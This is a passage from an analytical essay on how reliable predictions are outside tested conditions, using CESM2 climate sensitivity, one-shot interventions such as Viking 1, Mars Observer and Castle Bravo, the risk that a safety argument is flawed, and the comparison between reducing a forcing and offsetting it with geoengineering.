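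CESM2, a climate model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reproduced twentieth-century warming well and matched many present-day observations better than its predecessor. But it was unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide. Doubling the concentration eventually warmed the simulated climate by more than 5°C, compared with 2 to 4°C in earlier versions, and it was hard to tell from present-day observations whether that was realistic. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model Version 2*, ran the model under ice-age conditions, and it produced more than 11°C of cooling, about twice the best estimate of the actual cooling. They concluded that the model's projections of future warming were probably too high.

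CESM2 may respond too strongly both to greenhouse gases, which warm the planet, and to particles of air pollution, many of which cool it. Both increased during the twentieth century, so the two errors would have offset each other, which may explain how the model matched the observed warming. In the ice-age simulation, greenhouse gases changed but emissions of particles did not, so no second error would have offset an excessive response to the gases.

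In *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues later looked for the cause by changing one part of the cloud calculations at a time. They used a coarser version of the model, which cooled by 9.0°C in the first 100 years of the ice-age run. One cause was an old limit on the number of ice particles in a cloud. The developers had kept it when they adopted a new formula for how the particles form, although the two were incompatible. Removing the limit and calculating the clouds in shorter time steps reduced the ice-age cooling to 6.4°C and lowered the warming under doubled carbon dioxide from 6.1 to 4.0°C.

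The ice age guided the repair, so it is no longer an independent test of the repaired model, but other periods can still be used. The original CESM2 was also too warm in simulations of two hot periods, about 50 million and 3 million years ago, which makes a mistake in the proxies a less likely explanation for the ice-age result.

A past climate also never exactly matches the future one. In all eight versions of the model that Zhu and colleagues compared, clouds amplified the temperature change somewhat more under doubled carbon dioxide than under ice-age conditions. If CESM2 had passed the ice-age test, it could still have been wrong about a warmer world. Its failure is more informative, because the simulated cooling was over 4°C greater than the coldest end of the estimated range. How much we can learn from a past event also depends on how long it lasted, which makes it difficult to use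 volcanic eruptions as a test for solar geoengineering.

### Agreement among models

When several models give the same answer, the answer probably does not depend on the details in which they differ. It may still depend on something they have in common, as the ten forecasts of the oil price did. Suppose each of 12 models has an error made up of a shared part and an individual part, both with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the models reduces the individual part to about 0.3 but leaves the shared part at 1. An analyst who treated the models as independent, and looked only at how much they disagree, would expect the average to be wrong by about 0.3, but the typical error would be slightly more than 1.

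The UK projections of 2009 relied on a comparison of this kind. To estimate the model discrepancy, the project's scientists measured how far their model differed from 12 others and used the result as a stand-in for its distance from the real climate. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth object that the models share errors, because all have limited resolution and many use the same imperfect formulas. The project's own documentation acknowledged this and called the estimate a likely lower bound. But Frigg and colleagues worried less that the range of predictions was too narrow than that it was in the wrong place, since a wider range around the same centre might still miss the truth.

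The differences between models can also overstate a model's error. Otto and colleagues expected HadCM3 to reproduce observed global temperatures less accurately than it reproduced those simulated by a French model. It reproduced the observed temperatures more accurately, although its developers may have tuned it using the same period. Otto and colleagues propose sorting past predictions by how closely the models agreed and checking whether closer agreement went with smaller errors.

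Until someone has done that for the quantity in question, how strongly agreement between models supports a prediction depends on why they agree. Several other climate models of CESM2's generation were also highly sensitive to carbon dioxide, and researchers traced this to how they simulate clouds, as they had with CESM2. These models were therefore much weaker evidence for a high sensitivity than the same number of independent models would have been. The ice-age evidence was independent of them, and Zhu and colleagues concluded from it that models as sensitive as CESM2 probably overestimate future warming too.

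## Interventions that can be tried only once

When CESM2 simulated an ice age that was far too cold, its developers traced the fault to the simulated clouds and ran the model again. The failure used only computer time. Engineers can also learn from failures when they crash prototype cars or burst test pipes, because each wrong prediction extends the tested range. With some actions, however, a failure would destroy the means of trying again.

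### What makes an action one-shot

A one-shot intervention is an action unlike earlier ones whose failure would remove the chance to correct it and try again. Both novelty and irretrievability are matters of degree. An action is more novel the less it resembles what people have tried before, and more irretrievable the more its failure would reduce their ability to try again.

In a one-shot intervention, people have to rely on a prediction that nobody has checked, and they cannot use the outcome to do better next time. Many irreversible actions avoid the first problem because they are familiar. A surgeon cannot put an appendix back, but surgeons have removed millions of them and know from their records how often the operation goes wrong, much as a weather service can use its archive of forecasts to measure their accuracy. A baker's new recipe is untested, but the baker can learn from a ruined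 loaf and bake another.

An action with a deadline can be tried only once if its result would come too late for another attempt. If astronomers found an asteroid ten years before it would hit the Earth, and a spacecraft needed two years to reach it, engineers could strike the asteroid, measure how far its path had shifted, and still have time to send another spacecraft. With three years' warning, they would have only one try. A shield close to the Earth could be tried only once however early they built it, because nobody would know whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. In 2022 NASA shifted the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, so a strike on a similar asteroid would no longer be entirely new.

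Whether a business start-up can be tried only once depends on what counts as the attempt and who is making it. A company that makes running shoes can test one design after another, but it usually has limited money and closes when that runs out, so the company itself is a single attempt. An investor with shares in fifty start-ups expects many of them to fail and can learn from the failures.

An army can lose several battles and learn from them, but a conquered country cannot fight the war again with a better plan. How novel a war is depends on how much weapons and tactics have changed since the last one.

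An intervention is not likely to fail merely because it can be tried only once. NASA had never landed a spacecraft on Mars before Viking 1 arrived in 1976, and nobody could have repaired the lander if it had crashed. It landed safely, and Viking 2 did the same about six weeks later. People nearly always learn something useful before a one-shot attempt, and the question is whether they have learned enough. AI researchers disagree about the same question when they argue about a "first critical try".

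### Viking 1

Engineers can limit the harm from a mistake by building in a way to correct it. Viking 1's mission was planned for 90 days, but new commands sent by radio kept it working for more than six years, until one of them ended the mission.

*Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) reports that by 1982, three of the lander's four batteries had lost much of their capacity. Battery experts advised the operators to discharge the batteries to a set voltage rather than for a set time, and the operators sent the new instructions on 19 November. The instructions overwrote the data that the lander's computer used to point the main antenna at the Earth, and the expected signal from the lander did not come.

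By then the lander depended entirely on that antenna. One of its two receivers had failed, and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna. A smaller antenna could not transmit. In 1980 controllers had switched off the orbiter that used to relay the lander's data. In January 1982 they had added a safeguard in case the second receiver failed too. If no commands arrived for about two months, the lander would start transmitting on its own, but through the same antenna.

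The operators tried for four months to restore contact. They used an old simulation program to work out where the wrong data would point the antenna, and transmitted at high power, hoping a signal would reach the antenna from the side. For several days their commands were invalid because they had left out a required sequence. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), a statement from the NASA laboratory in charge, announced that engineers would listen once more in May for an automatic transmission, but NASA never regained contact.

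Conditions on Mars did not cause the mistake. Checking which memory locations were in use should have caught it, and running the simulation program before sending the commands might have caught it too. The case is therefore weak evidence that unfamiliar conditions cause careful engineers to fail. The same mistake would have taken an afternoon to fix on a computer in the next room, so the case is better evidence that a remote repair mechanism gives no protection against a mistake that disables the mechanism itself.

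### Mars Observer

Unfamiliar conditions probably played a larger part in the loss of Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992. In August 1993, after 11 months of flight, the spacecraft was due to pressurise its fuel tanks, three days before it was to fire its main engines and enter orbit around Mars. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* explains that the spacecraft first switched off its transmitter to protect its tubes from shock. The transmitter should have been working again after 14 minutes, but controllers never received another signal.

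NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes how investigators with no wreckage and no data from the moment of failure considered 59 possible failures and eliminated most of them. They could not prove the cause, but they thought a slow leak was the most probable. The main engines burned fuel with nitrogen tetroxide, a liquid that ignites the fuel on contact. During the flight, small amounts of it could have seeped through the valves meant to hold it back and condensed in cold tubing. Helium rushing in to pressurise the tanks would have swept it into the fuel line, where the reaction could have burst the tube. The escaping helium would have sent the spacecraft into a spin.

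Mars Observer's valves had a good record on satellites in Earth orbit, where the tubing stays warm and operators clear it regularly, so a valve does not have to hold back every trace of liquid for months. On the way to Mars, the valves had to do this in the cold. The investigators called this use of familiar parts outside their tested range of temperature and duration a "heritage trap".

After the loss, JPL tested valves of the same kind for less than two weeks and measured a surprising amount of leakage. At that rate, even valves without faults would have leaked one or two grams over 11 months. The investigators calculated that a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line would be a serious concern. Their explanation therefore also depends on an extrapolation. When Air Force researchers mixed the two liquids in similar tubing, most trials produced no surge in pressure. The investigators could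 not rule out three other causes, including a short circuit in the power supply.

NASA had learned a great deal from earlier missions and ground tests, and the flight was nearly trouble-free until its last day. No ground test could have reproduced 11 months of cold and weightlessness. But if the leak was the cause, a much simpler test of the valves would have given a warning. It was hard to know that this test, out of all the possible ones, mattered. A good start would have been to ask how long the valves had ever had to go without leaking.

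Switching off the transmitter made the failure harder to correct or learn from. The investigators thought that if controllers had left it on and pressurised the tanks in stages, they might have noticed the fault in time to correct it, and would very likely at least have learned what it was. NASA could still try again, and it later flew copies of several of the instruments on other spacecraft, but it had to plan those missions without knowing for certain what had destroyed this one.

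### The Maginot Line

In a war, each side can look for conditions that the other's plan does not cover. After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its eastern border. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks. In the popular account, the French expected the forts to keep the Germans out, and the Germans went around them.

The forts of the Maginot Line were meant to send the German attack elsewhere. Lyman's *The Maginot Line*, a review of a book by the historian Kevin Passmore, describes them as "a means to channel the enemy to the north". According to EBSCO's reference article *Maginot Line Is Built*, the garrisons would hold the border while France's mobile forces moved into Belgium and fought the Germans there. The forts' part of the plan worked, since the Germans kept one army group opposite the Line to hold the front and attacked further north.

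The French prediction of where the main attack would come was correct at first, but it failed when the Germans changed their plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* quotes the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, who says that the first three drafts of the plan, written between October 1939 and January 1940, aimed the main attack at Belgium. The Germans instead sent their main tank force through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that French commanders expected to slow any large army. The tanks came out behind the French and British forces in Belgium and cut them off.

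In 1938, General André-Gaston Prételat held exercises that tested the French plan under the conditions that mattered and showed how hard the Ardennes would be to defend. His estimate of how long the Germans would take to break through was within three hours of the time they took in 1940. Critics accused him of pessimism, and the army did too little in response to the exercises.

The plan was only partly to blame for the defeat. *Trying Not to Lose It*, a military study of the campaign, notes that earlier studies commonly blame French doctrine and the Allies' use of tanks. Allied armies freed France four years later, so the defeat was not completely irreversible, but France could not have reversed it alone.

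The German attack was also a one-shot intervention, because if the columns had got stuck in the forest, Germany might not have had another chance to win quickly. The attack succeeded. When each side in a war has only one try, one side usually succeeds if the other fails.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives the designers' best estimate of its yield as 6 megatons (the energy of 6 million tons of TNT), with a range of 4 to 8. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. All three give the actual yield as 15 megatons.

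The Castle Bravo device was the first American hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. When neutrons strike lithium-6, they produce tritium, another form of hydrogen, which fuses easily with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The designers treated the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, as practically inert. But the fastest neutrons in the explosion also produced tritium by splitting lithium-7.

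*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating the risk of rare catastrophes, describes this as a failure of the model rather than of the theory behind it. The designers understood the physics but had left one reaction out of their calculation, so their range of 4 to 8 megatons could not allow for it. The first full-scale test of a hydrogen device, in 1952, could not have revealed the omission because it had used liquid deuterium as fuel.

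Fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test spread over 7,000 square miles. It irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The bomb's designers could try again, and they exploded more bombs in the same series that spring with a better understanding of lithium. The people under the fallout could not undo their exposure. Those who decide on an action may therefore be able to repeat it even when the harm it does to others is permanent.

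### When the safety argument may be wrong

The designers of Castle Bravo had an argument that the explosion would not exceed 8 megatons, and the argument was wrong. Before a one-shot intervention, nobody can count how often such actions have failed, so a risk estimate has to come from an argument of this kind. Ord and colleagues point out that the estimate is then only the risk if the argument is sound. The full risk is

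P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and that in that case the risk is one in 1,000. Then

P(harm) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If a refined calculation gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. The correction matters much less for larger risks. If the report's figure had been one in 10,000, the same assumptions would raise the risk by only about 1 percent.

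Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments are flawed from the rate at which scientific journals retract papers. One analysis of biomedical research suggested that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. This is a rough guide at best. Journals fail to retract many flawed papers, but experts also check a major safety report more thoroughly than an ordinary paper.

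A better method is to check the theory, the model and the calculation separately, since an argument can fail at any of the three. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave something out, as with Castle Bravo. The calculation may contain a mistake, as in 1999, when NASA lost another Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units where metric ones were required.

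Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. One analysis concluded that a collider at Brookhaven in New York had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent.

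The safety case turned out to have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence that such disasters are rare, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to consider the evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the formula needs the probability of harm given a flaw as well as the probability of a flaw. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the first probability should be.

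Their next case was the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some feared might create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No one can be that sure of an argument, so the real risk depends almost entirely on how likely the argument is to be wrong and what would follow if it were. Ord and colleagues illustrated this with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw in the argument would have to be below 0.15 percent, even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000. They thought this too bold to assume without further argument. The collider has since run without disaster, but that would also be the expected result if the risk had been one in a million.

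One objection is that an unknown flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. But if the estimate is one in a billion, the risk can fall very little and rise a great deal. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel. On this answer, using the formula requires a separate judgement about which dangers are plausible.

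The risk from a flaw also shrinks when a second argument supports the same conclusion without depending on the first. Suppose each of two independent arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Both would be flawed only one time in a million, so adding the second argument would cut the risk from flaws by a factor of 1,000, from one in a million to one in a billion. Physicists used two such arguments to assess the black holes that the Large Hadron Collider might create. They argued that these black holes should evaporate at once, and that if they were stable and dangerous, those created by cosmic rays would already have consumed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

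It is as hard to show that arguments are fully independent as it is to show that climate models are. If the two arguments in the example shared an assumption with a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the risk from flaws would be about one in ten million, a hundred times higher than if the arguments were independent.

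## Reducing a cause versus adding something to offset it

When something people do has unwanted effects, they can usually do less of it instead of adding a risky intervention to counter those effects. Someone kept awake by coffee can take a sleeping pill or drink less coffee. People could counter the warming caused by carbon dioxide by reflecting sunlight, or they could reduce the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The sleeping pill and the reflected sunlight are offsetting forcings, which cancel the effect of another influence without removing that influence.

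Many people think that reducing the cause is the safer choice. Their argument has five premises:

1. A model is less reliable the further conditions are from its tested range.
2. Reducing a forcing moves the system back towards conditions that people have already observed, while an offset creates a combination that nobody has observed.
3. The system follows the forcing back.
4. The reduction has no large unknown effects of its own.
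5. People can carry out the reduction in time.

All five premises hold fairly well for the coffee drinker. She knows how she sleeps after one cup, the caffeine leaves her body within a day or so, and the worst surprise is likely to be a few days of headaches. In other cases, one or more premises fail.

### The uncertainty of each option

Suppose that a forcing F raises some quantity, such as a temperature, by aF, and that an offset G lowers it by bG. The result of having both is

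aF − bG

Nobody knows a and b exactly. Let F be 4, and let a have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If nobody acts, the expected rise is 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. There are two ways to bring the expected rise down to 1.6.

One is to halve F. The result is then 2a, which has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The other is to leave F at 4 and add an offset of G = 2. Let b also have a mean of 0.8, but a standard deviation of 0.3, because people have less experience of the offset. If the errors in a and b are independent, their variances add:

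variance = (4 × 0.2)² + (2 × 0.3)² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1

With the offset, the standard deviation is 1.0, two and a half times as large as for halving F. If the errors follow a bell curve and a rise above 2.4 would do serious harm, the chance of that harm is about 84 percent if nobody acts, 21 percent with the offset, and 2 percent after halving F.

Research on the offset can close only part of this gap. Even if scientists knew b exactly, the standard deviation would be 0.8, because all of F would remain and the response to it is uncertain.

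### Shared feedbacks

The errors in a and b are often related. If melting snow amplifies temperature changes more than scientists think, F warms the planet more than they expect, and G also cools it more than they expect. When the errors have a correlation ρ, the variance with the offset becomes

variance = 1 − 2ρ × 0.8 × 0.6 = 1 − 0.96ρ

Halving F leaves a variance of 0.4², or 0.16. Adding the offset leaves a variance of 1 − 0.96ρ, so it is the less uncertain choice only when the correlation ρ is above 0.875.

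| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation with the offset | Standard deviation after halving F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.875 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A high correlation between a and b does not by itself make an offset better than halving F. Suppose the offset is the exact opposite of the forcing, so b always equals a. The result is then 4a − 2a = 2a, the same as after halving F. Now suppose all the feedbacks act equally on both, but the offset also has an independent error e, so b = a + e. The result is 2a − 2e, which is the result of halving F plus a term that only adds uncertainty. With the standard deviations above, the correlation in this case is 0.67.

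The offset can do better than the reduction only if it responds to the shared cause more strongly than the forcing does. In the bottom row of the table, b is 0.3 higher than expected whenever a is 0.2 higher, so the offset is stronger when it is needed more. Someone could produce this effect deliberately by watching the results and adjusting G, if the results came quickly enough. Feedbacks that amplify everything in the same proportion do not produce it.

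The formula also assumes that the effects of F and G add, but in a nonlinear system they may not. Suppose there is an extra effect, cFG, only when both influences are present, and that c is as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Here FG is 8, so if the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the result rises from 1.0 to about 1.3. The uncertainty after halving F is unchanged, because there is no G. Measurements made before anyone tried the offset would contain no information about c.

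### What a single number leaves out

If the response is linear, halving a forcing halves all of its effects, including unnoticed ones, whereas an offset halves only the effect it was designed to cancel. For example, carbon dioxide makes the oceans more acidic as well as warming the planet. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, points out that reflecting sunlight would not affect the acidification. The comparison of means and standard deviations would have to be repeated for rainfall, for each region and for every other effect that matters, and one value of G can rarely suit them all.

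Amlodipine, a common drug for high blood pressure, widens the small arteries but does little to the veins, so pressure builds up in the tiny vessels between them and fluid leaks into the ankles. A doctor may treat the swelling by adding a diuretic, which makes the kidneys remove salt and water. This often does little for the ankles, because the body is not holding too much water overall, and it can cause dehydration, dizziness and low potassium. Lowering the dose of amlodipine usually reduces the swelling, but it also gives less control over blood pressure.

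Adding an ACE inhibitor is a better offset. ACE inhibitors widen the veins as well, which lets the fluid drain away, and they also lower blood pressure. Clinical trials have compared amlodipine plus an ACE inhibitor with amlodipine alone in many patients, so the combination is inside the tested range and the second premise gives no reason to avoid it. An offset is outside the tested range only when nobody has been able to test it together with the influence it is supposed to cancel.

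### Going back to observed conditions

The argument for reducing a cause rather than offsetting it needs the second premise, that the reduction leads to familiar conditions, because the unreliability of models does not by itself favour either option. In Physics Today's *Geoengineering carries unknown consequences*, a letter writer objects that scientists know the equations of the climate only approximately, that the system is highly nonlinear and that more than 30 climate models disagree. All of this also applies to predictions of a world with ever more carbon dioxide. The climate scientist Alan Robock said in Scientific American's *Starting, Then Stopping Geoengineering Could Dangerously Accelerate Climate Change* that there was no evidence that geoengineering was less risky than global warming, but a lack of evidence does not on its own favour either.

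Reducing carbon dioxide would return the atmosphere roughly to conditions that have already been observed. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the average concentration in 2025 at 425.6 parts per million, against about 278 before industrialisation. The forcing grows approximately with the logarithm of the concentration, so half of today's forcing corresponds to the square root of 278 × 425.6, or about 344 parts per million. The air last contained that much in the mid-1980s, when thermometers and satellites were already recording temperatures.

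But returning carbon dioxide to its 1985 level would not restore the other conditions of 1985. The oceans have absorbed heat since then, glaciers have shrunk, and the air over Europe and North America contains much less sulphur pollution. The combination may be new even if each value is familiar, as with the light foam ball in the falling-ball experiment. The reduced forcing would probably still be nearer to the tested range than a higher concentration or the present concentration with an offset, but it would not be within that range in every respect.

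### When the system does not follow

The switch in many electric kettles contains a slightly domed metal disc. As steam heats it, the disc bends a little, and at a certain temperature it snaps inside out and cuts the power. It snaps back only after cooling well below that temperature. Between the two temperatures, its shape depends on whether it was last above or below that range. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it can make the third premise false.

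The earlier example of a threshold had no distant state in which the system could settle, because x rose without limit. A further term that opposes very large values of x provides one:

dx/dt = F − x + x³/3 − x⁵/30

As F rises slowly from zero, x rises gradually until F reaches about 0.71, and then jumps to about 2.6. If F then falls, x stays above 2 until F drops below about 0.37. Suppose that someone raises F to 0.8, sees the jump and halves F to 0.4. The value of x settles at about 2.3, whereas the same forcing would have given 0.43 if F had never passed the threshold.

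Adding an offset of G = 0.4 also leaves x at 2.3, because only the net forcing, F − G, matters in this equation. Either method would have to push the net forcing below 0.37 to bring the system back. Hysteresis is therefore a reason to act before the threshold is crossed, and to prefer whichever method can act sooner or, once the threshold has passed, reduce the net forcing further.

Ice sheets can behave in this way. The top of a thick ice sheet is cold partly because it is high. If the ice melts, the new surface is lower and warmer, so it takes a colder climate to regrow the ice than it took to keep it. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2025) fear something similar for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. They think it is likely to shut down within 20 to 30 years unless people reduce global warming, and they call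 a shutdown the "point of no return" because it would lock in several metres of sea-level rise. They acknowledge that this contradicts the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and that scientists understand the threat poorly. At the launch of a US expert report on climate intervention, a member of the panel expressed the general worry more loosely, saying that the climate "doesn't go backwards. It goes different" (quoted in *Scientists*, The Nation).

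The speed of a reduction can matter as much as its size. Prednisone is a manufactured steroid that resembles cortisol, a hormone made by the adrenal glands. When a patient takes high doses for months, her glands make less cortisol. If she then stops suddenly, she doesn't have enough of either, and her blood pressure may fall so far that she dies. She had lived without prednisone for decades before treatment, so a dose of zero was well tested, but her glands were making enough cortisol then. Doctors avoid the danger by lowering the dose to zero over weeks or months, which gives the glands time to recover.

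### Cleaner air and hidden warming

Reducing one influence can also have a large effect if it was masking another. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur, which forms tiny particles in the air. These reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter, which offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases. According to Forster and colleagues, greenhouse gases that spread evenly through the air exerted a forcing of 3.58 watts per square metre in 2025. All human-made particles together exerted about −0.96, though this figure is much less certain, with a range of −1.58 to −0.40.

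People have been removing this accidental offset because the particles are deadly. Hansen and colleagues cite several million deaths a year from such pollution. In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, cut the permitted sulphur in most ships' fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 percent, and ships' sulphur emissions fell by about 80 percent. Scientists agree that this warmed the planet but disagree about how much.

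Farago, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of the influence of anthropogenic and natural factors*, produced a low estimate of the new rule's effect. They assumed that it added 0.1 or 0.15 watts per square metre, in line with most recent models, and calculated that it had warmed the planet by 0.028 or 0.043°C by the end of 2024. They attributed much of the jump in temperature from 2022 to 2023 to natural swings in the Pacific and Indian Oceans and to unusually warm water in the North Atlantic, the cause of which remains unclear.

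Hansen and colleagues gave a far higher figure. Global temperature rose by more than 0.4°C in two years. They attributed about half of this rise to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and most of the other half to the cut in ship pollution. A climate scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office, replied that their result fell outside most earlier assessments. Such strong cooling by particles would have made the 1980s, when this pollution peaked, colder than they were.

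Most of the gap comes from the forcing. In *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026) argue that models agree on about 0.1 watts per square metre because they share a mistake. Most of the models assume that ships emit relatively large sulphate particles, but most particles measured in exhaust plumes are less than 90 nanometres wide. The same mass of sulphur makes at least ten times as many of these smaller particles, and clouds respond to the number of particles. With smaller particles, the forcing in Smith and colleagues' model rose from 0.10 to between 0.19 and 0.31. It reached 0.41 when they also assumed that more of the sulphur turned into particles straight away. At the rate of warming that Farago and colleagues found, a forcing of 0.41 would have produced about 0.12°C of warming by the end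 of 2024.

The assumptions behind the estimate of 0.41 also brought the model closer to satellite data. One analysis of satellite measurements found that changes in clouds after the rule had added about 2.3 watts per square metre over the north-east Pacific. Smith and colleagues' model gave 0.13 there with the usual assumptions and 0.90 with those behind the higher estimate. However, in the published reviews of *Recent Modelling Studies* (2026), one referee thought the conclusion might be overstated for a study that used a single model. Another, Robert Wood, asked why no estimate that combined models with observations exceeded 0.14. He added that ships' particles had reduced the water in clouds along one busy shipping lane, the opposite of what the model predicted. The usual figure of 0.1 may well be too low, but nobody has shown that the true figure is four times as high.

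China's campaign against air pollution removed more sulphur than the shipping rule did, about 20 million tonnes a year against 8 million. Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration*, ran eight climate models ten times each with and without a cut of that size in East Asia. Across the models, the cut warmed the planet by an average of 0.07°C, give or take 0.05°C. One model warmed by 0.15°C and another cooled by 0.02°C, mainly because they simulated clouds over the North Pacific differently. Adjusted for natural swings, the rate of global warming rose from about 0.18°C a decade before 2010 to 0.25°C a decade afterwards. Samset and colleagues estimate that the clean-up contributed up to 0.05°C a decade, which would be most of the increase. *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade*,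 a news release from the American Geophysical Union, reports a statistically significant acceleration since about 2015, but that finding does not show what caused it.

Decades of temperature records have not settled the matter, because they show only the combined result of warming and cooling. In the notation used above, suppose that F is 4, G is 2 and people have measured the result, aF − bG, as exactly 1.6. Several pairs of values fit:

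| a | b | Rise with the offset in place | Rise after removing the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Hansen and colleagues think the IPCC underestimated how much particles cool the climate, and therefore also how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, since the two errors cancel in the historical record. To deal with this ambiguity, Farago and colleagues tried 160,000 combinations of feedback strength and particle cooling and kept those that reproduced past temperatures and ocean heat.

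These cases weaken the fourth premise, but they do not favour offsets in general. The surprise came from removing a cooling influence that people had added by accident, and the size of the surprise is uncertain because nobody knows how strong that influence was. The cases do complicate efforts to reduce greenhouse gases, because when a coal-fired power station closes, its sulphur leaves the air within weeks while its carbon dioxide stays. Closing the station may therefore cause a little warming at first, even though it prevents much more in the long term.

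The second premise can even support adding a new offset here. An article on the website Skeptical Science describes a small programme that would put just enough reflecting material in the upper atmosphere to replace the cooling lost as sulphur pollution ends. It would be used only if policymakers decided they needed it. The total cooling from sulphur would stay about the same, so the planet would stay closer to present conditions than with the clean-up alone. The new material would still be at a different height and in different places from the old pollution, so its effects on clouds and rainfall would differ.

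### Emissions and forcing

"Reducing the cause" can mean reducing emissions or reducing the forcing, and for carbon dioxide the difference is large. Emissions are what people add to the air each year, while the forcing depends on how much has accumulated there. The forcing therefore keeps rising after emissions fall, as long as carbon dioxide enters the air faster than it leaves.

Forster and colleagues report evidence that the growth of carbon dioxide emissions is slowing. The concentration of the gas in the air still rose by 15.6 parts per million between 2019 and 2025, or 2.6 a year. People emitted around 43 billion tonnes in 2025, and each additional 7.8 billion tonnes or so in the air raises the concentration by one part per million. Roughly 20 billion tonnes therefore stay in the air each year, while oceans and plants absorb the rest. If emissions fell by 10 percent, the concentration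 would still rise by about 2 parts per million in the first year. If emissions halved, the concentration would stop rising for a time. Emissions would have to come close to zero for the concentration to keep falling, and even then it would fall slowly. Gardiner notes that 10 to 15 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit remains in the air for ten thousand years.

Halving the forcing, as in the worked example, would require lowering the carbon dioxide concentration to 344 parts per million. That means removing some 640 billion tonnes from the air, or about 15 years of present emissions. In practice people would have to remove more, because the oceans and land would release some of what they had absorbed. Methane lasts only about a decade, and sulphur particles in the lower atmosphere last only days or weeks, so cutting emissions of these soon reduces their forcing.

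Realistically, cutting carbon dioxide emissions keeps the forcing from growing. This is still better than letting it grow and offsetting the increase, because the outcome is less uncertain. Suppose that F is 4 and would otherwise grow to 6. If emission cuts hold it at 4, the expected rise is 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If F goes to 6 and an offset of 2 brings the expected rise back to 3.2, the standard deviation is about 1.3 when the errors are independent. However, the cuts do not bring the expected rise down to 1.6, so if 3.2 is already dangerous, they are necessary but not sufficient.

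Politics also delays emission cuts. Gardiner reports that the chemist Paul Crutzen, who revived interest in solar geoengineering in 2006, considered emission cuts "by far the preferred way" and the hope of decisive cuts "a pious wish". Global carbon emissions had grown almost 30 percent between 1990 and 2005. Those who share Crutzen's view argue that people may one day have to choose between a catastrophe and an offset, and that the offset would be the lesser evil. Gardiner distrusts this reasoning because it suits people who would rather not cut their emissions, and their inaction would create the choice. His suspicion is reasonable, but it does not answer the argument, because people who inherit the problem may face that choice whoever was to blame for it.

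### The claim that survives

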